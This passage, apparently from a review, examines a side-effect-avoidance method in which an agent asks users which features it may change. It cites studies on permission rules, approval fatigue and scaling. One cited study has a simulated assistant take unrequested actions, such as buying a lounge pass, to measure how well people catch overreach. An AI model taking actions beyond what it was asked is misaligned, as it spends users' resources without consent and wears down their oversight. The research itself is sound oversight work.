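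Finer permissions make the search longer. If each of ten doors can be free, locked, or free as long as the agent closes it again, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of answers, compared with 1,024 if each could only be free or locked. Zhang and colleagues say that in the worst case, DomPolicies has to consider as many combinations as there are sets of states. They suggest simplifying in the safe direction, for example by always closing a door even if the user would sometimes let it stay open.

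People seem to attach many conditions to the permissions they give. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study of what influences people's decisions on an AI assistant's requests for their data. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which summarises the results, the 203 American participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". The same person would often share data such as their location with one app but not with another. Only "always" and "never" match the Michigan agent's free and locked features.

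People who can settle permissions in advance mostly choose to be asked each time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, another saw only the actions that a language model had flagged, and a third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

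| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests each person saw | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group that set rules, and its members saw a different selection of requests. But "allow" and "never" correspond to "free" and "locked", and people chose them for less than a fifth of the rules.

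The Michigan agent's questions are narrower than these rules. "May I dirty this carpet to reach this switch?" is easier to settle in advance than "May I ever delete anything?", so people may be more willing to answer it firmly. But they would be answering at the same point where Yan's participants allowed most of the unrequested actions.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle coding agents' requests. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve out of fatigue, and that tools distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. For the Michigan agent, this suggests returning free features to the unknown set when a task ends. It also suggests following up a refusal, because a user who says no to moving b1 may object to lifting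 it but not to sliding it.

### Dependent answers

If the user feels the same way about all rugs, the first answer settles the rest, but an agent that assumes the answers are independent will keep asking after a no. Suppose there are three rugs, each on a different route to the switch, and each is free to change with probability 0.5. If the answers are independent, the agent asks 1.75 questions on average before it finds a route or runs out of rugs. If all three answers are always the same, it asks one question half the time and three the other half, an average of two, when one would always be enough.

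An agent could learn such patterns from past answers, and the 2025 study of data access was meant to help designers automate permissions. As with the grouped boxes, the agent should use an unconfirmed pattern to choose its questions, but never to answer them.

### Scale

When DomPolicies has to solve a program for every set of relevant features, a computer solving 1,000 programs per second would need about 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Each program also grows with the size of the world, so the rate would fall.

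Adrià Garriga Alonso of the University of Cambridge assessed the method in *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, the abstract for a seminar on 30 May 2018 (Garriga Alonso, 2018). He calls it "reasonably efficient to compute" but lists three weaknesses. It works only with discrete states, the human feedback it needs probably does not scale well, and it does not account for every kind of positive or negative side effect.

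The linear program requires discrete states because it needs a separate variable for every state and action. In a continuous world, "different from its initial value" would also be far too strict, since a box that shifts slightly has changed position. The designer would have to choose a tolerance, and the guarantee would then cover only changes larger than that. The search for a question doesn't depend on discrete states, because it needs only the value of each policy and the features that policy changes, which another kind of planner could supply.

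The objection about feedback is weak for a single task, because the method is designed to ask very little, but it is stronger over many tasks. Each rug in each room is a separate feature, and because features are treated as independent, an answer about one rug never applies to another. A robot that asks two questions in each of 50 flats asks 100 questions, and by then its users may be approving requests without reading them.

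As Garriga Alonso notes, the rule blocks good side effects as well as bad ones. It forbids any change to an unknown feature, so an agent may not wipe a stain off a carpet unless the user has said that the carpet may change. The rule also does not cover noise, or damage that appears only after the task has ended, unless the designer models them.

The published paper does not mention the seminar, but its section on scalability answers part of the criticism. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts in the search affect only which question the agent asks, so "quick and dirty" versions can never do harm if the agent has a safe policy. This is a good answer to the worry about how long it takes to choose a question. But the agent still has to compute the final plan exactly, and the program for doing so may be too large to solve when the agent has many permissions.
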